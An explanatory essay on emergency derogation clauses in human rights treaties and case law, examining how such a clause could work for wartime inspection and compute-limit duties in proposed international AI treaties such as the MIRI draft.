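# Emergency suspension clauses in human rights treaties as a model for AI treaty duties in wartime

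## What is a derogation clause, and what would it do in an AI treaty?

A derogation clause is a treaty article that lets a state temporarily suspend some of its duties in war or another grave emergency, on conditions that the treaty sets. Lawyers call the suspension a derogation. The best-known examples, all from human rights treaties, are Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a United Nations treaty of 1966; Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) of 1950; and Article 27 of the American Convention on Human Rights of 1969. All three articles also list duties that a state can never suspend, such as the ban on torture, which together form the non-derogable core.

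A derogation clause might also suit a treaty on artificial intelligence. Researchers have drafted several agreements under which states would promise not to build the most dangerous AI systems, and most of these drafts depend on inspectors who enter data centres and check what the chips there are computing. A state at war has reasons to refuse inspectors: the data centre may run military software, an inspector may pass its layout to the enemy, and the army may want the chips at short notice. If the treaty offers no lawful way to suspend inspections temporarily, the government can break the treaty or leave it, and either way the ban on dangerous systems may collapse along with the inspections. Under a derogation clause, the government could announce that it was suspending some reporting or testing and remain bound by the ban. However, other states rely on those same inspections to know that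 the ban is holding.

### Derogation and its neighbours

The ICCPR allows derogation only in a "public emergency which threatens the life of the nation", and only as far as the situation strictly requires. For example, after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine declared martial law and notified the United Nations and the Council of Europe, the 46-state body behind the ECHR, that it was suspending some duties under both treaties, including those on free movement and public assembly. Ukraine remained a party to both treaties and was still bound by the ban on torture.

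Limitations and reservations also loosen treaty duties, and are easy to confuse with derogations. A limitation is a restriction on a right that the treaty allows even in normal times. The ICCPR protects peaceful assembly but permits restrictions that public safety requires, so police may reroute a march around a burning factory without the state declaring an emergency. A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change a duty for itself. The United States ratified the ICCPR in 1992 but reserved the right to execute people for crimes committed before the age of eighteen.

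A state may also suspend a treaty because another party has seriously broken it, under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which codifies the general rules on treaties. In February 2019 the United States stopped applying the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, saying that Russia had deployed a missile the treaty banned. Withdrawal goes further and ends the state's membership, usually after a notice period. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested its first nuclear weapon three years later.

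A state that derogates, by contrast, remains a party to the treaty. It has to point to an emergency of its own rather than another party's breach, and the duties it suspended resume when the emergency ends.

### Training runs, FLOP and thresholds

The draft AI treaties regulate training runs. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially changes an existing one. During a run, chips process large amounts of data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The size of a run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), a type of arithmetic operation, that it uses. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, performs close to 10^15 of these per second at the standard precision. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a legal duty begins.

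The fullest published draft treaty of this kind appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models by their capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They settled for counting the operations used in training, which a developer can estimate in advance and an inspector can check.

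The count is a rough proxy that becomes less accurate over time. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year as training methods improve. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would achieve roughly what takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. They therefore add restrictions on research into better training methods and let the treaty's technical body lower the thresholds.

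Their figures also show how quickly a large site could exceed a compute limit. Sixteen H100 chips would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, while a thousand would need twelve days, ten thousand a little over a day, and 100,000 under three hours. If a wartime clause allowed even a brief gap in inspection at a big data centre, that would be long enough for a forbidden run.

### What the MIRI draft would require

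Scher and colleagues want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define for legal purposes as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first two members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Each could also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the system day to day.

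Article IV bars parties from conducting or permitting any training run above 10^24 FLOP, or any run above 10^23 FLOP that further trains a model from before the treaty. The technical body may authorise exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology, but the United States or China can veto them. Parties may keep running their existing AI models on monitored chips. A government at war would therefore keep the systems it has but could not train larger ones.

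Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, just below the ban, are lawful but supervised. A party must report each such run before it starts and provide all the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors representing the United States and China must both be present at the site and approve the run in writing, and either may refuse. The technical body can later order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. In a war between the two countries, an American company adapting an existing model for the army with a run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP would still need written approval from a Chinese inspector on site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP, about a week's work for sixteen H100s, need no permission.

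The reporting duties extend to hardware. Any group of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a declared facility. Each party has 120 days from the treaty's start to file a register of the location, type and number of these chips, and must update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, but here the draft does make an exception for emergencies. A party that moves chips urgently for safety or security reasons may notify the others "as soon as practicable", and the technical body checks afterwards that the transfer took place as reported. Evacuating a data centre in wartime seems to fall under this exception.

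Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would then show what the declared chips are doing. If a party has credible evidence of a violation at a site elsewhere, it may request a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice. The host must give access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call, and no party has to accept more than twenty such visits a year. But the Council must agree by consensus, and its founding members are the two states most likely to face a request. Under this wording, either state could block an inspection of its own territory, in peace as well as in war.

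An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, was published online to accompany a 2025 book on the same danger. It has the same FLOP thresholds but distributes power quite differently. An international agency approves the supervised runs, and a run counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond or ask for more time within 30 days. Challenge inspections need only a majority on a council of fifteen states. A state at war could not block an inspection with its own vote, and one hostile inspector could not hold up its training. The later draft gives the two rivals much more control over each other, which may make it easier for them to sign but harder for them to operate once they are enemies.

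The testing duties in the MIRI draft are comparatively light. Under Article XIII, the technical body may require evaluations of models that parties have trained within the limits, and its own officials conduct them. The results serve mainly to show whether the thresholds are still low enough. Models don't have to pass an evaluation before use, although the separate power to pause a training run gives bad results some force.

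### How the thresholds compare

Other proposals would set the limit elsewhere. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to check them. Four specify a ban in FLOP. They are the MIRI draft and three proposals from 2025: a plan for a "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The other four focus on verification, which is how parties check each other's compliance, and do not specify a number.

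| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Ban on computing speed above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second |

The training compute limits in the strictest and loosest bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues deliberately set their limit below the compute used to train the leading models of the time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24.

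Developers publish few such figures for their largest models, so the size of the 2026 frontier is partly guesswork. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents already existed in 2025. At the working rate that Scher and colleagues assume, a cluster of 100,000 running for a hundred days would perform about 8.5 × 10^26 operations. The largest training runs of 2026 are therefore probably hundreds of times above the MIRI threshold and somewhere near the 10^27 threshold. Under the MIRI draft, a belligerent would give up every new model of the kind leading companies now build. Under the two looser proposals, it would give up perhaps only the next generation, and a treaty body might find it easier to insist on that in wartime.

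The speed limit in the last column also matters in emergencies. It restricts how fast a facility may compute, whatever the total. A cluster limited to 10^19 FLOP per second would need more than three years of continuous work to reach 10^27 FLOP, while one running at 10^20 would need about four months. If engineers could build the limit into the hardware so that it held while inspectors were away, suspending inspections for some months would be far less dangerous than under a limit on totals alone. It is very uncertain whether they could, and a state determined to cheat would attack the hardware first.

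### What existing texts provide for war and security

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues has no clause that lets a party temporarily suspend its duties, and no article on what happens to the treaty if parties go to war with each other. It addresses security in other ways.

One provision is a permanent accommodation for facilities that are sensitive for national security, such as those of armies or intelligence agencies. The technical body may rely more on automated checks there and give foreign inspectors less physical access. This resembles a limitation in human rights law, since it applies in peacetime and leaves the duty in place. It would ease some of the pressure on a government at war, but only at sites the technical body accepts as sensitive. Those might not include a commercial data centre that the army takes over in the first week of fighting.

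Under the draft's default rule, a party must power down any chips about which the technical body cannot get enough assurance, and inspectors or approved devices must keep confirming that they are off. The text also considers on-chip switches that would let the Executive Council disable the chips remotely. A state that expelled its inspectors during a war would therefore have to shut down its large AI clusters, including those that run permitted models. A derogation clause would do roughly the opposite and let the chips run while the checks were suspended. Scher and colleagues chose shutdown because an unmonitored chip could be used for anything.

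The other way out is withdrawal under Article XV, which uses a formula familiar from arms control. A party may leave if it decides that extraordinary events "related to the subject matter" of the agreement have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it must give 12 months' notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses almost the same formula but requires 90 days' notice. A war over territory may have nothing to do with AI, so a strict reader could deny that it meets the test, although the withdrawing state decides that for itself.

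The conditions for leaving are unusually strict. During the notice year, the departing state must place its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under control that the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. It also remains subject to enforcement after it leaves, because Article XII permits "Protective Actions" against any state, party or not, on credible evidence that it is trying to develop superintelligence in breach of the agreement. These actions range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. They must be proportionate and a last resort, and the draft forbids using them as a pretext for wider military aims.

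Together, these articles leave a government at war with poor choices. It can admit inspectors it believes to be spies, shut down its clusters, or give up its chips over a year to leave the treaty. It can also refuse and risk an attack that other parties have agreed in advance not to treat as aggression. The terms are intentionally severe because Scher and colleagues fear that one departure would start a race. But a government that only wants foreign officials out of its buildings until the fighting stops has no lawful way to ask for that. This gap is the best argument for a derogation clause in such a treaty. The obvious objection is that a government planning a forbidden training run would make the same request.

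The other proposals in the comparison offer little guidance on this. Koopmanschap and Barten sort them by technical measures, from satellite images to chip registers, and set aside legal problems, sovereignty problems and how parties should respond to a violation. They warn that such problems may become constraints before the technical limits do.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, uses exemptions, a simpler approach than a derogation clause. It obliges its parties to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but sets no limit on training runs. Under Article 3, a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", though it must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions.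 The same article excludes defence: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

Unlike a derogation, an exclusion of this sort requires no emergency and no notice, and it never ends. It also preserves no core of duties, because defence projects are outside the convention from the first day. That may be tolerable in a convention about courts, public services and private companies, but it would defeat the purpose of a treaty against dangerous training runs, since a defence ministry could run the very project the treaty exists to prevent.

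### AI treaty-making in late 2026

As of late November 2026, no binding international agreement limited the size of training runs. The United States and China, which any such agreement would need, were still discussing how to warn each other of accidents. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which uses the American government's new term "super intelligence" (SI) for AI, reported on 16 November that in September the two sides had discussed an emergency mechanism for serious AI incidents but had not yet put it into operation. Communication so far has depended on direct contact between senior officials. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected talks that week to cover warnings about safety problems and sharing methods for testing advanced systems.

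The United States did sign one agreement that month, the San Francisco Declaration. It and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, agreed to protect AI supply chains from theft, smuggling and economic pressure. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings. On 19 November, the day Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

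Even modest reporting duties would have little existing law to build on. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a commentary for Project Syndicate, expect that binding and verifiable agreements between the United States and China will take a long time. They point out that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. The White House accord on superintelligence, a set of company commitments, doesn't require reports to regulators either. The main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has more regulation but, in their account, no single specialised body for AI safety. If the United States joined a treaty like MIRI's, it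 would need new law before it could collect the information it had promised to share.

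## When may a state suspend its human rights duties, and who checks?

Unlike the MIRI draft, the three human rights clauses let a government at war lawfully pause some of its duties, but they attach conditions, and outsiders can later find that the government failed to meet them. The conditions are similar because the clauses have a common origin. The ECHR's drafters worked from an early text of what became ICCPR Article 4, and the American Convention followed later. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights has no such clause, and neither does the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which continues to apply in emergencies.

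A Council of Europe report on derogation practice distinguishes a derogation, a legal act under the treaty, from the domestic measures that make it necessary. If a government orders a curfew, the curfew is the domestic measure, and the derogation is the government's claim to the other parties that an emergency excuses it from a duty the curfew might breach. Governments rarely concede a breach when they make this claim, and usually write that their measures "may" involve a derogation. The European Court of Human Rights first checks whether a measure was lawful under the ordinary text and turns to Article 15 only if it was not.

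Each treaty has its own supervisors. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg gives binding judgments on complaints by individuals and by states. Until 1998, a European Commission of Human Rights examined cases first. The Court's registry last updated its non-binding guide to the case law on 31 August 2026. *Ghid privind art. 15 din Convenția europeană a drepturilor omului* (2026) is a Romanian translation of that edition. The UN Human Rights Committee, made up of eighteen independent experts, supervises the ICCPR. It examines reports from states and, where a state has agreed, complaints from individuals. The Committee cannot issue binding judgments, but its reading of the treaty carries weight with lawyers and courts. Its main statement on derogation is *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001). The Inter-American Court of Human Rights decides cases under the American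 Convention against states that accept its jurisdiction.

### The three clauses compared

| Condition | ICCPR Article 4 | ECHR Article 15 | American Convention Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "public emergency which threatens the life of the nation"; does not name war | "war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation" | "war, public danger, or other emergency that threatens the independence or security" of the state |
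| Official proclamation | Required | Not in the text | Not in the text |
| Extent of the measures | Only what the situation strictly requires | Same | Same |
| Other international duties | Measures must be consistent with them | Same | Same |
| Discrimination | None "solely" on grounds of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin | Not in the text | None on the same grounds; omits "solely" |
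| Time limit | No fixed maximum | No fixed maximum | Only for the period strictly required |
| Notice of the start | Immediately, with the provisions suspended and the reasons | "Fully informed" of the measures and reasons; no deadline | Immediately, with the provisions suspended and the reasons |
| Notice of the end | On the date the derogation ends | When the measures have ceased | The state must give a planned end date at the start |

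### War alone is not enough

The drafters of the ICCPR left the word "war" out of Article 4, its emergency clause, because they did not want a United Nations treaty to seem to plan for something the organisation existed to prevent. A war can still be a public emergency under the article, but according to the UN Human Rights Committee, a state may derogate during an armed conflict only if, and only as far as, the situation threatens the life of the nation. On the Committee's reading, a country that sends a few aircraft to a distant coalition war while its courts and elections go on as before could not suspend freedom of assembly at home.

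The ECHR names war, but the European Court of Human Rights has never had to define it, because serious violence short of war is likely to qualify as another public emergency. The Court defined "public emergency" in 1961, in its first case on the clause. According to its *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023, an earlier edition in English), the phrase means "an exceptional situation of crisis or emergency which affects the whole population" and threatens the organised life of the community. The danger must be actual or imminent, though a government need not wait for disaster. A crisis in one region can be enough. The restrictions that the treaty allows in normal times must also be plainly inadequate to deal with the crisis.

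The Siracusa Principles, which 31 experts in international law drew up in Sicily in 1984, set out a more detailed test. The principles are not binding, but the Committee refers to them. Under their definition, a threat to the life of the nation must affect the whole population and all or part of the territory. It must also endanger people's physical safety, the state's independence or territory, or the basic working of institutions that protect rights. Economic difficulties alone do not qualify, nor does internal unrest unless it poses a grave and imminent threat.

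As worded, the American Convention sets a looser test, since a government can argue that something threatens its "security" long before the nation's life is at stake. It partly compensates by limiting the suspension to a period of time.

The ICCPR alone requires the state to proclaim the emergency officially. The Committee regards this as essential to the rule of law, because a proclamation obliges the government to act within its own constitution even when it might prefer not to. In practice, the requirement is fairly easy to meet. When two men detained in Northern Ireland argued before the Strasbourg court that Britain had never proclaimed an emergency, the judges replied that the Home Secretary's statement to the House of Commons fitted the idea of an official proclamation well enough.

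### Each measure needs its own reason

Even in an emergency, the government must show that each measure is strictly required. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, this requirement limits how long a measure lasts, where it applies and what it covers. The Committee also expects governments to try ordinary limitations first. It believes the normal power to restrict movement or assembly is generally sufficient in a natural disaster, a violent mass demonstration or a major industrial accident, so derogation from those rights would not be justified.

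Even when nobody disputes that a country under attack needs to suspend freedom of movement, each order restricting movement must be strictly required. A night curfew in a city under shelling may meet that test, but a ban on leaving a quiet town 800 kilometres from the front may not, and a resident can still rely on freedom of movement to challenge it. The suspended right therefore continues to constrain the government. In the Committee's words, no provision, however validly a state has derogated from it, "will be entirely inapplicable to the behaviour of a State party".

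*Domenjoud v. France*, decided in 2024, illustrates this rule. After the terrorist attacks of November 2015, France declared a state of emergency and told the Council of Europe that it aimed to prevent further terrorist attacks. The authorities then used the emergency law to confine people to their homes during the Paris climate conference, on suspicion that they were planning violence at protests. The Court accepted that an emergency existed. But for one of the two applicants, the government had made no detailed assessment of what he had done and could not convincingly show that confining him served to fight terrorism, so the derogation did not cover his confinement. Under an AI treaty with the same rule, a party that suspended inspections in wartime would have to justify keeping inspectors out of each data centre, because the war alone would not justify keeping them out of all of them.

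Measures taken under Article 4 must also respect the state's other international duties, above all the laws of war. In 2024 the Court applied the same condition to Turkey and ruled that its derogation could not excuse the arrest of a judge of a United Nations criminal tribunal who had diplomatic immunity. Turkey had arrested him after the attempted coup of 2016.

The texts differ on discrimination, but the differences matter less than they seem to. The ECHR clause doesn't mention discrimination, but the Court considers whether a measure discriminates unjustifiably when deciding whether it was proportionate. The Committee holds that some elements of the right to non-discrimination can never be suspended, although Article 4 of the ICCPR doesn't list that right among those protected from suspension.

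### How long, and who must be told?

The Committee says that derogations must be exceptional and temporary, and that the government's predominant aim must be to restore normal conditions. The Strasbourg court has never required that they be temporary, and it has accepted emergencies that lasted for many years, as in Northern Ireland. But it expects governments to keep reviewing whether they need the measures, and it applies the test more strictly as the danger subsides. A power that was lawful in the first weeks after a coup attempt can therefore become unlawful two years later, even if its wording has not changed.

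The Inter-American Court has insisted more on limits fixed in advance. In *Zambrano Vélez v. Ecuador* (2007), it considered a decree that sent the armed forces to fight crime but set no geographical limit or end date and did not name the rights it suspended. The court found that Ecuador had breached Article 27.

In the European system, notice makes the derogation public and informs the other parties, who share responsibility for enforcing the treaty. The Secretary General of the Council of Europe must pass each notice on to them as soon as possible. Governments normally send a letter explaining the purpose of the emergency laws, with copies attached. They may send it after the measures have begun, but without avoidable delay. Twelve days was prompt enough in the Irish case of 1961, but three months was too long when Britain derogated for Cyprus in the 1950s. The Court has been lenient about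 content, accepting notices that did not list the articles concerned when neither side objected.

The Court is stricter when a government gives no notice at all. In July 2026, in a case brought against Hungary by the Rainbow Mission Foundation and others, it restated that a government cannot rely on Article 15 without an official and public notice. Without one, the government must defend its measures under the treaty's ordinary rules.

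The ICCPR requires a state that suspends rights to notify the other parties immediately, and to notify them again if it prolongs or widens the emergency. The UN Human Rights Committee complains that many notices have been only summaries and that some states have sent none. It has sometimes discovered an emergency only by chance, while examining a country's routine report. It therefore claims the power to examine a state's emergency measures whether or not the state has given notice of them. An AI treaty body would find it much harder to examine measures without notice, because a news report can reveal a curfew but not what a data centre is computing.

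### Four emergencies in Strasbourg

The first case came from Ireland. In July 1957 the Irish government brought special detention powers into force against the Irish Republican Army (IRA), and held Gerard Lawless, a suspected member, in a military camp until December without bringing him before a judge. The government said that a secret army was operating on its territory, that this army's attacks across the border endangered relations with Britain, and that the violence had grown alarmingly since autumn 1956. According to the European Court of Human Rights' factsheet *Derogation in time of emergency* (2022), the judges decided that Ireland had "reasonably deduced" that an emergency existed. They then asked whether ordinary criminal law would have been enough, whether detainees had safeguards and whether the government had used the powers for their stated purpose, and ruled for Ireland. The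 judges reviewed the evidence themselves, but on the existence of an emergency they asked only whether the government's conclusion was reasonable.

Greece received much less deference. Army officers seized power there in April 1967, and the next month the new government told the Council of Europe that it had suspended some constitutional rights. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case. Greece argued that the European Commission of Human Rights could not review how a revolutionary government kept itself in power. The Commission disagreed, heard evidence, and concluded in November 1969 that the emergency did not exist. It also faulted Greece for not sending copies of all the relevant measures and for reporting some of them four months late. The following month Greece announced that it was leaving the Council of Europe. It returned in 1974, after the dictatorship fell.

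*Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978) set the standard of deference that the Court has used ever since. From August 1971 until December 1975, the authorities in Northern Ireland arrested and interned suspects without trial in response to what Britain called the longest and most violent terrorist campaign in either part of the island. Britain sent six notices of derogation. Ireland did not deny that there was an emergency, but argued that internment went further than Article 15 allowed. The Court held that national authorities, who are in direct contact with "the pressing needs of the moment", are better placed than an international court to decide whether an emergency exists and what it requires. It gave Britain a "wide margin of appreciation", or room to make its own judgement, and accepted internment as strictly required. The derogation did not cover Britain's interrogation methods, which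 the Court found inhuman and degrading, because Article 15 allows no derogation from the ban on such treatment.

In *A and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the Court accepted that Britain faced an emergency but ruled against the detention measure it had adopted in response. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain wanted to detain foreign nationals whom it suspected of links to al-Qaeda but could not deport because they might face torture at home. Eleven detainees argued that no emergency existed, since the threat was neither imminent nor temporary and no other European state had derogated. The Court rejected that argument, giving weight to the views of the government and Parliament and to those of the British judges, all but one of whom had found the danger credible.

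The detention scheme nevertheless failed. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had ruled in December 2004 that the scheme was unjustifiably discriminatory because it allowed foreign suspects to be detained but left equally dangerous British suspects free. When the government asked the Strasbourg Court to disagree, the Court replied that if a country's highest court has found a measure unnecessary, it will decide otherwise only if that court misapplied Article 15 or reached a manifestly unreasonable result. The government could rely on the Court's deference to national decisions when arguing that a threat existed, but that deference also strengthened the British judges' ruling against the scheme.

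### Is the Court too deferential?

Many critics believe the European Court of Human Rights defers too much to governments. The legal scholar Berindea describes its approach as predominantly deferential, giving governments considerable latitude both in identifying an emergency and in choosing the response. Critics also complain that the Court tolerates emergencies that never end. Kushtrim Istrefi and Stefan Salomon call these "entrenched derogations" in the title of their contribution to ECHR Blog's *Special Issue on ECHR and Derogations* (2019).

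The critics' strongest example is Northern Ireland. In November 1988 the Court ruled that British police had held terrorism suspects too long before bringing them to a judge. Less than a month later, Britain sent a notice of derogation instead of shortening the detention, and in *Brannigan and McBride* (1993) the Court accepted the notice as a genuine response to an emergency. Judge Martens, who voted with the majority, criticised the wide margin it had applied. The Human Rights Committee later called Britain's emergency powers in Northern Ireland "excessive" and suggested that Britain consider withdrawing its derogation. When a detainee cited these remarks to the Court in 2001, it found nothing in them to show that Britain had breached the ICCPR.

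The Siracusa Principles support the critics on this point, providing that national authorities' judgement cannot be conclusive when a supervisor decides whether measures were strictly required. The Committee likewise asks for an objective assessment of the actual situation under each article.

The Court defends its deference on the grounds that a government sees intelligence and events that judges cannot fully reconstruct several years later, and that the government bears the responsibility if an attack succeeds. The case law also looks less deferential on closer reading. In the Northern Irish and Turkish cases where the judges readily accepted that there was an emergency, the other side had usually not disputed it. When someone did dispute it in detail, the government sometimes lost. Greece lost in 1969, and Armenia lost in 2021 in a case about a state of emergency during demonstrations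 after an election. Armenia could not show that the protests, though large and possibly violent, threatened the life of the nation.

The judges have also examined the measures a state takes more closely than its claim that an emergency exists. They accepted that Turkey faced a public emergency after the attempted coup of 2016, but still ruled against it repeatedly. Several people had spent months in prison under an ordinary provision that required evidence of strong suspicion and that Turkey had not changed during the emergency. The authorities had no such evidence, so the judges found that these detentions were not emergency measures that a derogation could cover. In another case they accepted that Turkey could use a simplified procedure to dismiss public employees involved in the coup, but found a breach because the Turkish courts had not seriously examined one dismissed man's arguments.

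On balance, the critics are right about the trigger for suspension. A government that claims an emergency in good faith, and can point to some violence, will nearly always have its claim accepted. The Court's defenders have a stronger case on individual measures, where it has found many breaches, though usually late. Its judgment in *A and Others* came more than seven years after the derogation, and after Parliament had repealed the detention power. Such a judgment can still bring a former detainee compensation, but it would be of little use against a forbidden training run that took three hours.

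### Ukraine's notices since 2015

Ukraine has used the clause since 2015, before the full-scale war began. On 21 May that year, during the fighting with Russian-backed forces in the east, its parliament adopted a declaration of derogation from both the ICCPR and the ECHR. The government sent its notice on 5 June, and the Council of Europe (2015) registered it four days later. The notice covered the rights to liberty, a fair trial, private life and an effective remedy in parts of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. One measure allowed terrorism suspects to be held for up to 30 days without a court order, instead of the usual 72 hours.

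Whether the Court reviews a derogation can depend on whether the parties raise it. In *Khlebik v. Ukraine* (2017), a convicted man could not have his appeal heard because his case file was in territory that the government no longer controlled. Neither he nor the government asked the Court to consider Ukraine's derogation, so the judges decided the case without considering it.

Ukraine's derogation after the full-scale invasion was much wider. Its notice was dated 28 February 2022, and the Council of Europe (2022) forwarded it to all member states. The derogation applied throughout the country and covered private life, religion, expression and several other rights, as well as free movement and assembly. UNN's *Ukraine informed the Council of Europe about a partial derogation* reported that the martial-law rules allow military commanders to restrict movement, inspect people's belongings and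 seize private or communal property for state needs.

Ukraine narrowed the derogation on 4 April 2024, while the war continued. According to the Council of Europe's *Note of Information* (2024), it no longer covered five provisions:

- Article 4(3), on forced or compulsory labour
- Article 9, on freedom of thought, conscience and religion
- Article 13, on the right to an effective remedy
- Article 14, on discrimination
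- Article 16, on the political activity of foreigners

Two of these changes probably made little difference. Article 4(3) lists kinds of work that do not count as forced labour, including military service and emergency service, and Article 16 allows states to restrict the political activity of foreigners. Both provisions permit state action, so a government doesn't need to derogate from them. The changes to Articles 9, 13 and 14 mattered more because Ukraine could no longer use the derogation to defend measures that restricted religion, denied people a remedy or discriminated against them. Suspending Article 14 had been awkward from the start because Ukraine is also a party to the ICCPR, which forbids discriminatory emergency measures.

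Some news outlets mistook the notice for a new suspension. Meduza's *Ukraine partially suspends participation in European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) listed the rights that the government could still restrict, including privacy of the home and correspondence, family life and freedom of movement. The Council of Europe's *Ukraine disregard false information concerning derogations* (2024) replied to such reports that the derogation had become significantly smaller. The confusion suggests that, under any treaty with a derogation clause, outsiders can misread even a notice that restores duties as one that suspends them.

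The April notice was the twentieth update since 2015, according to Ukraine's foreign ministry in Ukrinform's *MFA clarifies what it means to derogate from obligations*. The ministry sends one after each extension of martial law. The Dutch Treaty Database records a further Ukrainian entry dated 10 November 2025. These unusually regular notices have given the other parties a public record of which duties Ukraine claims to have suspended and when. The parties have had much less guidance on whether each measure was necessary. The European Court of Human Rights' 2026 guide cites no judgment on whether the 2022 derogation was valid.

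### Fighting without derogating

Russia sent no such notices about its war in Ukraine, although it remained a party to the ECHR until September 2022. This was consistent with general practice, as parties to the ECHR have fought in many places outside their own territory without ever derogating for such an operation.

There are at least two explanations for this. Governments may think the treaty does not apply to their soldiers abroad, because it protects only people within a state's jurisdiction. The Court partly accepted that view in 2021, in a case about the 2008 war between Georgia and Russia, but only for the phase of active fighting. In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), it declined to take the same view of Russia's planned attacks across Ukraine. Governments may also doubt that they could meet the conditions for suspension. The British judge Lord Bingham remarked in 2007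 that a state could hardly claim a threat to the life of its nation from an overseas peacekeeping operation it had chosen to join and could leave.

A government that fights abroad without derogating seems to face a problem when it takes prisoners. The permitted grounds for detention in Article 5 of the ECHR do not include holding enemy soldiers or dangerous civilians until the fighting stops. The Geneva Conventions, which contain many of the laws of war, expressly allow it. The Court had to reconcile the two treaty regimes in *Hassan v. the United Kingdom* (2014). British troops captured Tarek Hassan in Iraq in April 2003, during the invasion, and held him in a camp while they established whether he was a combatant or a threat. They cleared him for release within days. His brother brought the case, arguing that Britain could not rely on a power outside Article 5 because it had not derogated.

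The Court held that Britain did not need to derogate from Article 5 to detain people in an international war. Under the general rules on interpreting treaties, judges may consider how the parties have applied a treaty and what other international law binds them. The parties had consistently detained people in international wars without derogating, and the Third and Fourth Geneva Conventions gave them detailed powers to do so. The judges therefore read Article 5 as allowing detention that complied with those conventions and was not arbitrary. They limited this reading to international armed conflicts and to governments that expressly ask for it.

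Four of the seventeen judges dissented on this point. In their view, Article 15 was the treaty's route for suspending Article 5 in war, and a government that had not taken it should not get the same freedom through interpretation. The majority reasonably answered that the Geneva Conventions already protect prisoners of war and that nobody expects an army to release captured soldiers during a battle. But the judgment weakened the incentive to derogate. A government that relies on *Hassan* must obey the laws of war, but it need not tell the other parties in advance which duties it is setting aside or when it will resume them.

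## Which duties can never be suspended, and why those?

Even a government that meets every condition for derogating cannot suspend some duties. Each of the three human rights treaties lists these duties by article number. The list in the ECHR itself has four rights, the ICCPR's has seven articles, and the American Convention's has eleven, plus the judicial guarantees that people need to enforce those rights.

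| Protection | ECHR Article 15 | ICCPR Article 4 | American Convention Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Article 2, except deaths from lawful acts of war | Article 6 | Article 4 |
| Freedom from torture and inhuman treatment | Article 3 | Article 7 | Article 5 |
| Freedom from slavery and servitude | Article 4(1) | Article 8(1) and (2) | Article 6 |
| No retroactive criminal punishment | Article 7 | Article 15 | Article 9 |
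| Recognition as a person before the law | Not listed | Article 16 | Article 3 |
| Conscience and religion | Not listed | Article 18 | Article 12 |
| No imprisonment for inability to fulfil a contract | Not listed | Article 11 | Not listed |
| Family | Not listed | Not listed | Article 17 |
| Name | Not listed | Not listed | Article 18 |
| Rights of the child | Not listed | Not listed | Article 19 |
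| Nationality | Not listed | Not listed | Article 20 |
| Participation in government | Not listed | Not listed | Article 23 |
| Judicial guarantees essential to these rights | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |

Four protections appear in all three lists: the right to life, freedom from torture, freedom from slavery, and the rule that a state may not punish people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them. The International Law Association (2020), a worldwide body of international lawyers, calls this common core narrow.

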